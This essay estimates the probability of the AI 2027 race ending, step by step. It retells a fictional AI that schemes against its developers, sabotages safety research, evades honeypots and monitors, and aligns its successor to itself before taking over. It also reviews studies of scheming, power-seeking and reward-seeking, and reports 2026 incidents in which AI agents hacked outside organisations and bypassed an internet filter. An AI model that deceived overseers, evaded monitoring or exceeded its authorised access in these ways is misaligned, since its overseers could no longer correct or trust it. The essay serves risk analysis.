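# How Likely Is the AI 2027 Race Ending? Its Assumptions and Their Probabilities

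## The race ending and the seven steps it depends on

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop between 2025 and 2030. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up the development of their successors. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival, trails a few months behind. In the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain finds signs that its best system is working against it, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and humans keep control of AI. In the other, the race ending, the company carries on, and by the middle of 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. The likelihood of the race ending depends on several separate events, any of which could turn out differently.

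Four people wrote the content of AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, leads the project and supplied much of the narrative. Eli Lifland is a forecaster, Thomas Larsen had done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and Romeo Dean handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote several drafts to make them readable. Lifland gave the fullest account of the work in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety research. Lifland said he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo.

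The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. It says it was not aiming at any particular ending. The race ending came first, and the team later added the slowdown ending, which it does not recommend as a plan, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which participants play through the arrival of advanced AI, and took comments from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives looser counts of "more than a dozen" exercises and "hundreds" of reviewers.

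Those exercises start from April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it thinks nothing later in the story comes close to a robust prediction, and the entire race ending takes place after that point. Eight to fourteen people play for four hours, and the results vary. In some games the AI follows human intentions, in others it does not, and a few end in a world war. Games like these are good at exposing a move that no real government would make, but they can't be used to estimate how often an outcome would occur in reality, because the players act on the beliefs they brought with them.

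### The story, September 2027 to mid-2030

By September 2027, OpenBrain has been using AI for months to write its code and run its experiments. China stole one of its earlier models in February, and DeepCent is about two months behind. That month, OpenBrain produces Agent-4. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed, making roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week.

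Agent-4 has not absorbed the Spec, the document of goals and rules that OpenBrain trains its models to follow. Training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and could check honesty only in a few narrow areas, so Agent-4 wants to succeed, learn and gain influence, and has almost no concern for people. It understands that its goals differ from its developers' and is willing to scheme against them, which AI 2027 calls adversarial misalignment. Instead of trying to escape, it plans to keep earning trust until it can design the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.

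Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, finds evidence against it. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using its full ability to sabotage that work. Probes of the model's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, a public uproar follows, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem.

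Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. From November, Agent-5 works inside OpenBrain, where it is better than every human at company politics and ensures the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China's leader, whose own safety researchers have frightened him, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses. In December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders begin consulting Agent-5, many of them for hours a day. The AI Futures Project marks this as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. After this point of no return, they could no longer stop an AI that wanted to remove them.

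In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public and the economy booms. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments open special economic zones with few regulations, where AI directs human workers in building factories that make robots. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Meanwhile, DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, has recognised what Agent-5 is doing. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, though with different goals, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans.

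Their agreement becomes a public peace deal in 2029. Each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Both governments believe it will look after Americans, Chinese and everyone else, but it combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and starts to spread into places where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

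In the race ending, AI takeover (the lasting loss of human control) is settled around the end of 2027, and extinction (the death of all or nearly all humans) comes about two and a half years later. An AI that had taken over would not have to go on to cause extinction.

### What the authors claim for it

The AI Futures Project gives predictive accuracy as its goal, though one could object that nobody can predict a chemical spray in 2030. Lifland told Filan that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the large questions (rough timing, whether the AI is misaligned, how far government gets involved), the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. For smaller details, it had to choose something. For example, Lifland recalled putting perhaps 10% or 20% on the goals they gave the AI, and no alternative was an obviously better pick.

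He also explained why the team did not just choose the most likely event at every moment. If each month carries a 3% chance of some wild event, the best guess for any single month is that nothing wild happens. But the chance of no wild event in three years is 0.97^36, or about 33%. A story with no strange events would therefore be less realistic than one with some, even though each strange event in it will probably never happen. Lifland thought that the team had, if anything, included too few.

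So an objection to the spray or the insect-sized drones does little to weaken the scenario. The large turns matter more, and the claim about them is weaker than it may sound, because a story can take the most likely turn at every fork and still be improbable as a whole. And at least one turn isn't the most likely one by Lifland's own estimate, since he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%.

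### Seven links

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. For a chain of events like this one, the useful number for each step is its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened.

An invented example shows why the condition matters. Someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a company's best AI will turn against it, and a 50% chance that the company would keep using the AI if that happened. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If the company would certainly keep using a loyal AI, the overall chance that it keeps using its AI is 30% plus the 40% chance that the AI is loyal, or 70%. Multiplying 60% by 70% gives 42%, which is too high because the 70% includes the cases in which the AI is loyal.

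The race ending, as written, requires all seven steps to happen.

1. The AI becomes adversarially misaligned. Sloppiness or flattery would not be enough: it has to know that its goals differ from its developers' and act against them on purpose.
2. Warning signs do not stop its use. People with the power to shut the system down see evidence of trouble and keep it running.
3. It aligns its successor to itself. Agent-4 has to solve a problem that defeated OpenBrain's researchers, and do so without their noticing.
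4. Government comes to depend on it, until officials almost always accept its recommendations, including those about weapons.
5. No comparable AI sides with humans. In the scenario the only AI able to see through Agent-5 is DeepCent-2, which has reasons of its own to keep quiet.
6. A robot economy makes humans unnecessary. Factories and robots under AI direction can maintain and enlarge themselves without human labour.
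7. It kills them, although by then they can no longer stop it.

The middle steps overlap in time, since the robots and the bargain between the two AIs are both set in 2028, but each makes sense only if the earlier steps have happened.

Lifland's short retelling for AXRP has fewer steps. Once the company decides to race, the misaligned AIs shape the next generation to their own goals, spread through the company and the government because they are so useful, build up industry, and kill almost everyone. In his version, the warning signs mark the point where the two endings diverge, and the Chinese AI is a party to the sham deal. Both should be separate steps, because the race ending depends on them. One changed vote on the committee would have produced a tie on whether to keep racing. If DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, had been loyal to its makers, it could have told them in early 2028 what Agent-5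 was doing, and China's leader already feared that at the time.

### The entry condition and its date

The chain assumes an AI that does AI research better than any human, which OpenBrain has by September 2027 in the scenario. According to Lifland, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median (the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not) when the writing began, but that median had moved later by the time of publication. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was their single most likely year when the scenario came out and that their medians were somewhat later. Their published forecasts mostly concern an easier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the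 median for the automated coder at mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had become slightly shorter and that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. A third forecaster on the team, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so any slowdown would make the dates later. The AI researcher that the chain assumes should arrive after the automated coder, since research also takes judgement about which experiments to run. When he spoke to Filan, Lifland's median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence, an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive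 task, was two years, though he gave some chance to its taking more than ten.

The best-known technical critique of the scenario, which a blogger writing as titotal published in 2025, attacks only this timeline. Its main target is the curve behind the original forecast. The forecast extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of coding task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI can complete at a set success rate. Lifland had put about 45% of the weight on a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, then all later doublings together take a limited time as well:

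T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling period. With a first doubling of four months, the pace AI 2027 cited for 2024 onward, that takes forty months, before any allowance for AI speeding up its own development. On such a curve, it hardly matters whether a superhuman programmer needs a horizon of a month or a decade. The result depends mostly on the assumed 10%, which rested on judgement.

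Lifland conceded much of this to Filan. He said the 10% was a crude choice that seemed roughly reasonable, and that the model gave no uncertainty range for it. The model also overstated how much AI assistance would speed up progress, because it ignored diminishing returns to research. He credited titotal and an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, with finding real faults, but rejected titotal's view that this kind of forecasting has little value. He still defends the upward bend. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length effectively has an infinite horizon, so a curve that ends there must at some point rise faster than an exponential. The argument doesn't show when the bend comes, and Lifland agreed that this depends on people's intuitions.

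Someone who accepts titotal's whole case can move the entry condition to 2040 but still faces the same seven links. The date does matter indirectly. Lifland expects a late automated coder to be followed by a slow climb to superintelligence, because both would be signs that each gain in ability takes more computing power and research. In the scenario, about two months pass between Agent-4's first appearance and the day Agent-5 starts work. A slower climb would give the people in charge more time to find out what they had built.

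## Step 1: the AI comes to have goals opposed to its developers'

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has by September 2027 unintentionally built an AI that knowingly works against its developers. Developers cannot write goals directly into a neural network, so they can only train it towards the Spec and watch what it does. A model that has only learned to appear to follow the Spec will pass most of the same tests as one that has absorbed it.

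### From helpful assistant to schemer

The AI Futures Project gives a specific account of how training could produce such an AI, which it calls speculation. The account begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text from the internet. Because all kinds of people wrote that text, the network learns to imitate all kinds of authors, and it picks up human concepts such as honesty and harm about as well as people do. At this stage it knows little about itself and has no settled character, and the AI Futures Project considers it harmless.

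Next, the company trains the model to play one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant made by OpenBrain. In the scenario, the model comes to play this character by default, and in the process it learns what it is and what situation it is in.

Agency training then undoes much of this. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, uses the term for heavy reinforcement learning on tasks that a model carries out by itself over half an hour or more. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, and strict honesty sometimes lowers the score. Training can therefore loosen the model's concept of honesty, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Or it can change how the model weighs its duties, so that being helpful justifies lying to get the job done.

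The most consequential change begins as sensible behaviour. Gathering information, collecting resources and impressing people help with almost any task, which is why researchers call them instrumentally convergent goals. At first the model pursues them to be a better assistant. But reasoning each time about how they help takes computing power and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and keeps the behaviour. The model ends up pursuing knowledge and influence for their own sake.

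OpenBrain's models become less aligned with each generation. Agent-2, from early 2027, is mostly aligned, though it flatters people a little and sticks to the company line. Agent-3 is misaligned but not adversarial. It is honest only about things that training could check, and it prefers what looks good to its overseers over what is good. It isn't introspective enough to see how far it has drifted, and it mostly just does its work. When the company uses it to help align Agent-4, it more or less tries to, but fails for the same reasons as the human researchers.

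Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through a much larger training run, in which virtual corporations made of its copies practise long projects. Agent-3 can no longer follow Agent-4's thinking, so OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 to help supervise itself, which quietly fails. A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being switched off, since that happens all the time in ordinary work, but the collective wants to keep going because, as with human organisations, surviving helps it get everything else it wants. The collective also understands that OpenBrain wants something different.

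Drift of the kind that produces Agent-3 is plausible, because people and companies constantly drift that way. Becoming an adversary is a bigger change. Kokotajlo lists several things that can happen when training rewards behaviour that conflicts with an AI's principles. The AI may drop the principle, keep its wording but change what it means, or learn not to think about the subject. It may come to believe something convenient, as a young engineer who thinks the military is unethical might reconsider after a good offer from a defence contractor. Training might also never find the higher-scoring arrangement and so leave the goals unchanged. Most of these outcomes produce an AI that fools itself and so has no reason to scheme.

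On AXRP, Lifland explained the jump as the result of reflection. The AI has competing drives, becomes capable enough to think about them philosophically, and tries to fit them into one framework, much as people do. In the scenario, the instrumentally convergent goals end up taking priority. But reflection could also lead the AI back towards its original character. A person who realises that they have been cutting corners sometimes stops, and an AI that still gave some weight to the original character might decide that the drift was a mistake. Nothing in the scenario rules this out, and the claim that reflection would favour the instrumentally convergent goals is probably the least supported part of the mechanism.

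### What an AI might end up wanting

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo sorts the goals that an AI like Agent-3 might have into six groups and argues both sides of each.

The AI might follow the goals written in the Spec, because the company trains on that document and openly aims for this outcome. But the graders make mistakes, and will sometimes reward a model for appearing honest when the Spec requires it to be honest. A model that followed the Spec in those cases would receive less reward, and training would change it.

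The AI might instead follow its developers' intentions, even where the Spec gets them wrong. AI systems already understand human intentions well. But understanding an intention doesn't mean adopting it, and hundreds of employees will not all intend the same thing. The grading also uses the Spec directly, but mostly doesn't take its writers' hopes into account.

A third possibility is that the AI learns an unintended version of either, keeping only some of the principles or interpreting their wording in a convenient way. Kokotajlo's example is a Spec that tells the model to act in humanity's best interests. The model might conclude that humanity would be better off with slower AI development, but thinking about this would take time away from its tasks, so training favours a model that believes its present work already serves humanity. The argument against this possibility is that a misaligned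 AI might stop thinking in terms of the Spec at all.

The AI might want reward for its own sake. A model with any other goal will sometimes score lower than one that aims only at the score, so training will push it towards that aim. But conflicts between the other goal and the score may be too rare to matter over a finite training run. Few people apart from drug addicts are obsessed with their own reward circuitry, so humans offer little precedent for reward-seeking. An alert safety team could also catch a reward-seeker by offering it a reward for something the Spec plainly forbids.

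The AI might also learn to pursue a proxy, something that went along with high scores in training but no longer does later. In the clearest example, researchers trained a small network to find a piece of cheese in a maze and always put the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. Both goals had earned the same score in training, and the corner happened to be easier to learn. Instrumentally convergent goals are a special case of proxies. An obvious objection is that the intended goals would earn a high score too, so it isn't clear why the network would learn a proxy instead.

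The last group contains all other goals, including those that come from ideas about AI absorbed from science fiction or from moral views the AI reasons its way to. Most conceivable goals fall here, but it is hard to explain convincingly how an AI would arrive at any particular one.

An AI could also mix them. Kokotajlo describes one that obeys the Spec in the small share of cases where it is explicit and chases reward the rest of the time, like someone who thinks of themselves as an altruist, spends their life on their career, and would still jump into a pond to save a drowning child. Three of the authors then gave their credence that each kind of goal would feature prominently in a system at Agent-3's level:

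| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written goals | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to 250% or more because several kinds of goal can be prominent at once, so they can't be converted into a probability of misalignment. The three also disagreed widely, with Larsen giving reward 5% and Kokotajlo giving it 50%.

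### One unlikely goal and a likely misalignment

Lifland recalls a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% that the AI comes to value instrumentally convergent goals for their own sake, which is a narrower outcome than any row of the table covers. The figures in the row for proxies are higher because that row also includes every other proxy, and because a goal can be prominent without being the main one.

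Misalignment can be likely even if the particular goal in the story is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that training has a 25% chance of giving an AI the intended goal and a 15% chance of giving it each of five unintended goals, one of which is Agent-4's. The intended goal is then the most likely single outcome, but the chance of misalignment is 5 × 15%, or 75%. Showing that Agent-4's goal is far-fetched would remove at most 15 of those 75 percentage points, and fewer if some of that probability shifts to the other unintended goals.

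The same arithmetic can also overstate the probability. Step 1 requires an AI that knowingly works against its developers, and some unintended goals wouldn't lead to that. For example, an AI that reads the Spec slightly leniently could cause minor trouble for years without ever plotting anything. If only three of the five unintended goals would lead an AI to work against its developers, the figure for this step falls to 45%.

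The team relied on judgment rather than a calculation when it chose to make the scenario's AI misaligned. When Filan asked on AXRP how the team had decided this, Lifland said it was probably just the team's median view going in, and that such views are hard to change. He said he himself was generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. The team came closest to estimating that chance in its goals forecast, where members disagreed even about what success would look like. Kokotajlo expected an aligned AI to follow the Spec, while Lifland leaned towards it following the intentions behind the Spec.

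Lifland has since tried a very simple model in which the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power a company spends on alignment, relative to what it would spend going full speed on capabilities, and on how good its leaders' decisions are. He doesn't think the model captures the hard part of the problem. A useful forecast would start from the goals that a specific training process could plausibly produce and work out how strongly testing, retraining and design changes select among them, but nobody knows how to estimate that. The estimates for step 1 therefore rest on the opinions of a few well-informed people, without a curve that critics could challenge, as they could with the timeline forecast.

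### The case for expecting good behaviour

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts, is more hopeful about this step. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he argues that language models already know the full complexity of human values, which people used to worry nobody could teach a machine. Developers can use that knowledge by having an AI grade another AI's behaviour against written principles. The models also seem friendly, and their failures are more often bizarre than cunning. A model that can't stop talking about goblins is a more familiar problem than one that waits for the perfect moment to strike.

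The standard reply is that such training covers only a few of the situations an AI will meet. Alexander answers with research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, led it to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as deceiving people. If bad behaviours are linked like this, good ones may be too, and training some of them could strengthen the rest. Agency training would work against this, but Alexander hopes the result would resemble a workaholic high achiever who still wouldn't commit murder to earn an extra dollar. He puts the probability that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity at 20% with companies' present level of safety effort, or 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage. He adds that his optimism probably comes from not knowing the techniques well enough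 to see their flaws.

OpenAI researchers have since tested the bundle idea in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They trained two models with the same amount of computing power, one with only standard reinforcement learning and the other with 5% of the data replaced by conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, including tests of deception, scheming and cheating on tasks, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and its declines on three. In a stricter version, these conversations were only about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. The trait-trained model also degraded less when the researchers later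 trained it to give unsafe medical answers.

This is a small-scale version of the contest in the scenario, between a little character training and a great deal of task training. The character training had a wide effect, which is evidence against the idea that agency training must wear away the helpful persona. It is less clear how closely the persona's traits are tied together. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that, across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of about 0.11, so a model that does well on one test is only slightly more likely to do well on another.

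The tests also grade what models write and do. In AI 2027, the rate of fabricated results falls during Agent-3's honesty training, and OpenBrain can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. A higher score on a deception test could have either explanation. For current models, greater honesty seems more likely to me than it does to the scenario's safety team, but the score alone can't show which explanation is correct.

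Alexander's point about bizarre failures has some measurements behind it too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their mistakes into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, as it would if it steadily pursued a wrong goal, and high variance if its wrong answers scatter. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "incoherence". On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

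That is evidence against Agent-4, though weaker than it first appears. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and the main measure counts departures from a correct answer, so an AI that did its assigned work perfectly while pursuing its own aim would show no error. Combining many attempts also reduced incoherence, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 cooperating copies of Agent-4.

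### Tests for power-seeking and scheming

The scenario's mechanism implies that more reinforcement learning should make an AI seek power more. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model with saved copies from many stages of its training. They gave 16 of those copies the same 76 test scenarios, and another AI judged whether each answer contained reasoning associated with things like avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate was 25% before preference training, 38% after it, and 46% early in the reinforcement learning that followed, then fell to 12% in the finished model.

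The early rise in that curve fits the scenario's steady build-up of power-seeking, but the later fall doesn't. The exact height of the peak is doubtful because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers there. The reinforcement learning in this experiment also rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. Kokotajlo calls the training behind early reasoning models a baby version of the agency training he has in mind. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that power-seeking reasoning in an answer doesn't establish that the model has a matching internal goal.

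*SchemeArena* (2026) reports far higher rates from a different design. When researchers gave AI agents an explicit long-term goal, the agents schemed, meaning they pursued the goal covertly, in 74% to 81% of cases. The four models included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both well behind the current frontier. The result shows that a model with a goal will readily deceive people to reach it. But the researchers supplied that goal, whereas step 1 requires the goal to come from training. Agents of this generation often needed the explicit instruction to scheme reliably. The study warns that more goal-directed successors may pick up hidden objectives from much weaker cues.

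### How developers rate their own models

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of this risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, claims that its models had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, only limited misalignment that depended on context. This implies that nothing like the scenario's Agent-4 existed yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with the more capable Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had also rated very low. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, the rating was nonetheless higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year.

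A rating like this combines a model's goals with its capabilities, so it can rise as models become more capable even if their goals stay the same. It also depends on the tests behind it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic model's assessment, argues that the "very low" verdict rests partly on comparisons or tests that the company's own findings cast doubt on. It claims that the verdict is more confident than the methods allow, not that the model is unsafe. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test also broke into the systems of outside organisations, and their developers' response is directly relevant to step 2.

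## Step 2: the warning signs do not stop it

In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team works out roughly what Agent-4 is doing in the same month that the model appears. A newspaper prints the story, and a ten-member committee with the power to stop Agent-4 hears the case for doing so but keeps it running. Short summaries of the race ending can wrongly suggest that the AI hides its plans until it is too late.

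People would stop an AI like Agent-4 only if evidence of its scheming came to light, the evidence was persuasive, and the people in charge acted on it with a Chinese rival two months behind. Suppose, for illustration, that these have chances of 80%, 50% and 60%, each given that the earlier ones happen. The chance that people stop the AI is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%, leaving a 76% chance that it stays in use. That 76% includes cases where no evidence comes to light, which differ from the scenario as written but have the same result.

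### How the safety team becomes suspicious

OpenBrain puts Agent-3 in charge of testing Agent-4. Many of the tests are honeypots, staged situations in which an AI could misbehave and apparently get away with it. The honeypots fail because they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's everyday work, so it recognises them and behaves. Agent-3 also doesn't think very hard about whether it is informing the humans accurately.

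Adding noise to copies of Agent-4 is a better test. Noise usually makes a network perform worse, so the team suspects sabotage when the noisy copies get better at some alignment research but not at most other tasks. The probes, trained on many examples of bad behaviour, often go off when Agent-4 is working, sometimes on tasks unrelated to deception or takeover.

The team needs these indirect methods because Agent-4 reasons in strings of numbers instead of English. The AI Futures Project concedes that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story considerably more hopeful. This is a large concession because the evidence of misalignment would also be stronger.

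### Evidence without proof

Each warning sign has an innocent explanation. In ordinary AI work, some prompts give better results than others for no obvious reason, and probes raise false alarms, so as far as OpenBrain knows, every alarm about Agent-4 could be false. The safety team has also studied model organisms, AIs that researchers deliberately make misaligned, and found that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. That is alarming, but it shows only that Agent-4 could be scheming undetected.

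The less worried researchers argue that even if Agent-4 is misaligned, it can't do much harm, because it runs in secure data centres and Agent-3 checks its code. This argument is weak because Agent-4 is much cleverer than Agent-3 and is in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours made a video of the scenario whose narrator calls what the team has "evidence, not proof". But whether proof is necessary depends on the cost of stopping. In the simplest version, if *p* is the probability that the AI is scheming, *D* the harm if a schemer stays in use, and *C* the cost of stopping, then it makes sense to stop when

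p × D > C

Someone who thinks losing the lead to China would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover should stop once *p* passes 10%, while someone who thinks it would be half as bad should wait until *p* passes 50%. So the executives and the safety team could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to stop. If stopping would only halve the chance of disaster, both thresholds double. OpenBrain demands even more before it will stop, since it has generally put the burden of proof on anyone who objects since the spring.

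### The vote and the other chances to stop

In September the safety team asks the company's leaders to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a new system that is transparent, even if less capable. The leaders are interested, but they think a pause could give China control of the future. Then the memo leaks, even though the company had pushed out some employees sympathetic to AI safety during an earlier security clampdown, fearing they would leak information.

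The public is furious. Congress issues subpoenas, one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits demanding a pause. The White House has several worries, including job losses and OpenBrain's power. It responds by taking a share in running the company, putting officials on an Oversight Committee. This eases the fear that OpenBrain has become too powerful, but it does not change Agent-4's goals.

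The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that a slowdown would lose the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The compromise may be the most believable detail in the scene, because members can vote to carry on while feeling that they have responded to the warning.

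The scenario's team chose the continuation it found most plausible, so the 6–4 result doesn't imply a 60% chance. The narrow margin does suggest that the team thought the decision could have gone the other way.

There are also later chances to stop. Weaker AIs flag some of the lies in Agent-4's research, and the alignment team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones. In November, OpenBrain debates whether Agent-5 is safe to use internally and then starts using it. Later that month, the president turns down China's offer of a pause, although most Americans support negotiating.

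With the leaders' decision in September and the committee's vote, there are four occasions on which people could have stopped. If each had an independent 20% chance of going the other way, the chance of carrying on through all four would be 0.8^4, or about 41%. But the decisions are not independent, because people who have publicly decided that a system is safe don't like to reverse themselves, and after the vote Agent-4 takes more care to avoid giving the worriers new evidence. The early decisions matter most for the same reasons.

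### What players chose in the exercises

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises are the closest thing to a rehearsal of this decision. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of them. Other participants played the American president, the president's chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

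Because of the dice, the other players can't assume the AI is working against them. In one game, the AI was loyal and kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities. The American players were horrified because they assumed it was misaligned. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

These anecdotes don't give a rate at which players vote to stop. The most relevant comparison comes from a person who played two unusual versions of the game. In one, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, only China had this attitude, and the AIs won easily. This suggests that it matters a great deal which government takes the warnings seriously, since China has much less leverage. But the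 organisers assigned the attitudes in advance, so neither game shows whether a real president would choose to pause.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on a larger body of evidence. It covers 43 games, over four years, of a different exercise called Intelligence Rising. AI developers usually raced each other, players running companies often gave safety a lower priority, and cooperation was hard to achieve. This supports the race ending more than it undermines it, but it is the impression of the people who ran the games, and the players weren't facing Agent-4's particular combination of warning signs.

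### What companies did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies faced a real decision of this sort. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which had been taking part in a test of hacking ability, had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

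METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked.

OpenAI thus took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents. Such a delay could matter in a worse crisis. In a crisis exercise about a robot insurgency, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advising the American president favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

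On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-oriented reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

The next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use, broadly defined, for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), linked the decision to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*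 (September 2026), linked it to agents' probing of American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). According to the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

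On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

### How much the pauses count for

These decisions are evidence against step 2. Two leading companies gave up valuable work in the middle of a race because of behaviour much less frightening than a plan to seize power. OpenAI also responded more strongly when problems recurred, first pausing for two weeks and later pausing until new safeguards were in place. It would be odd for a company to halt training because an agent had contacted a chatbot and then ignore signs that its best model was thinking about takeover.

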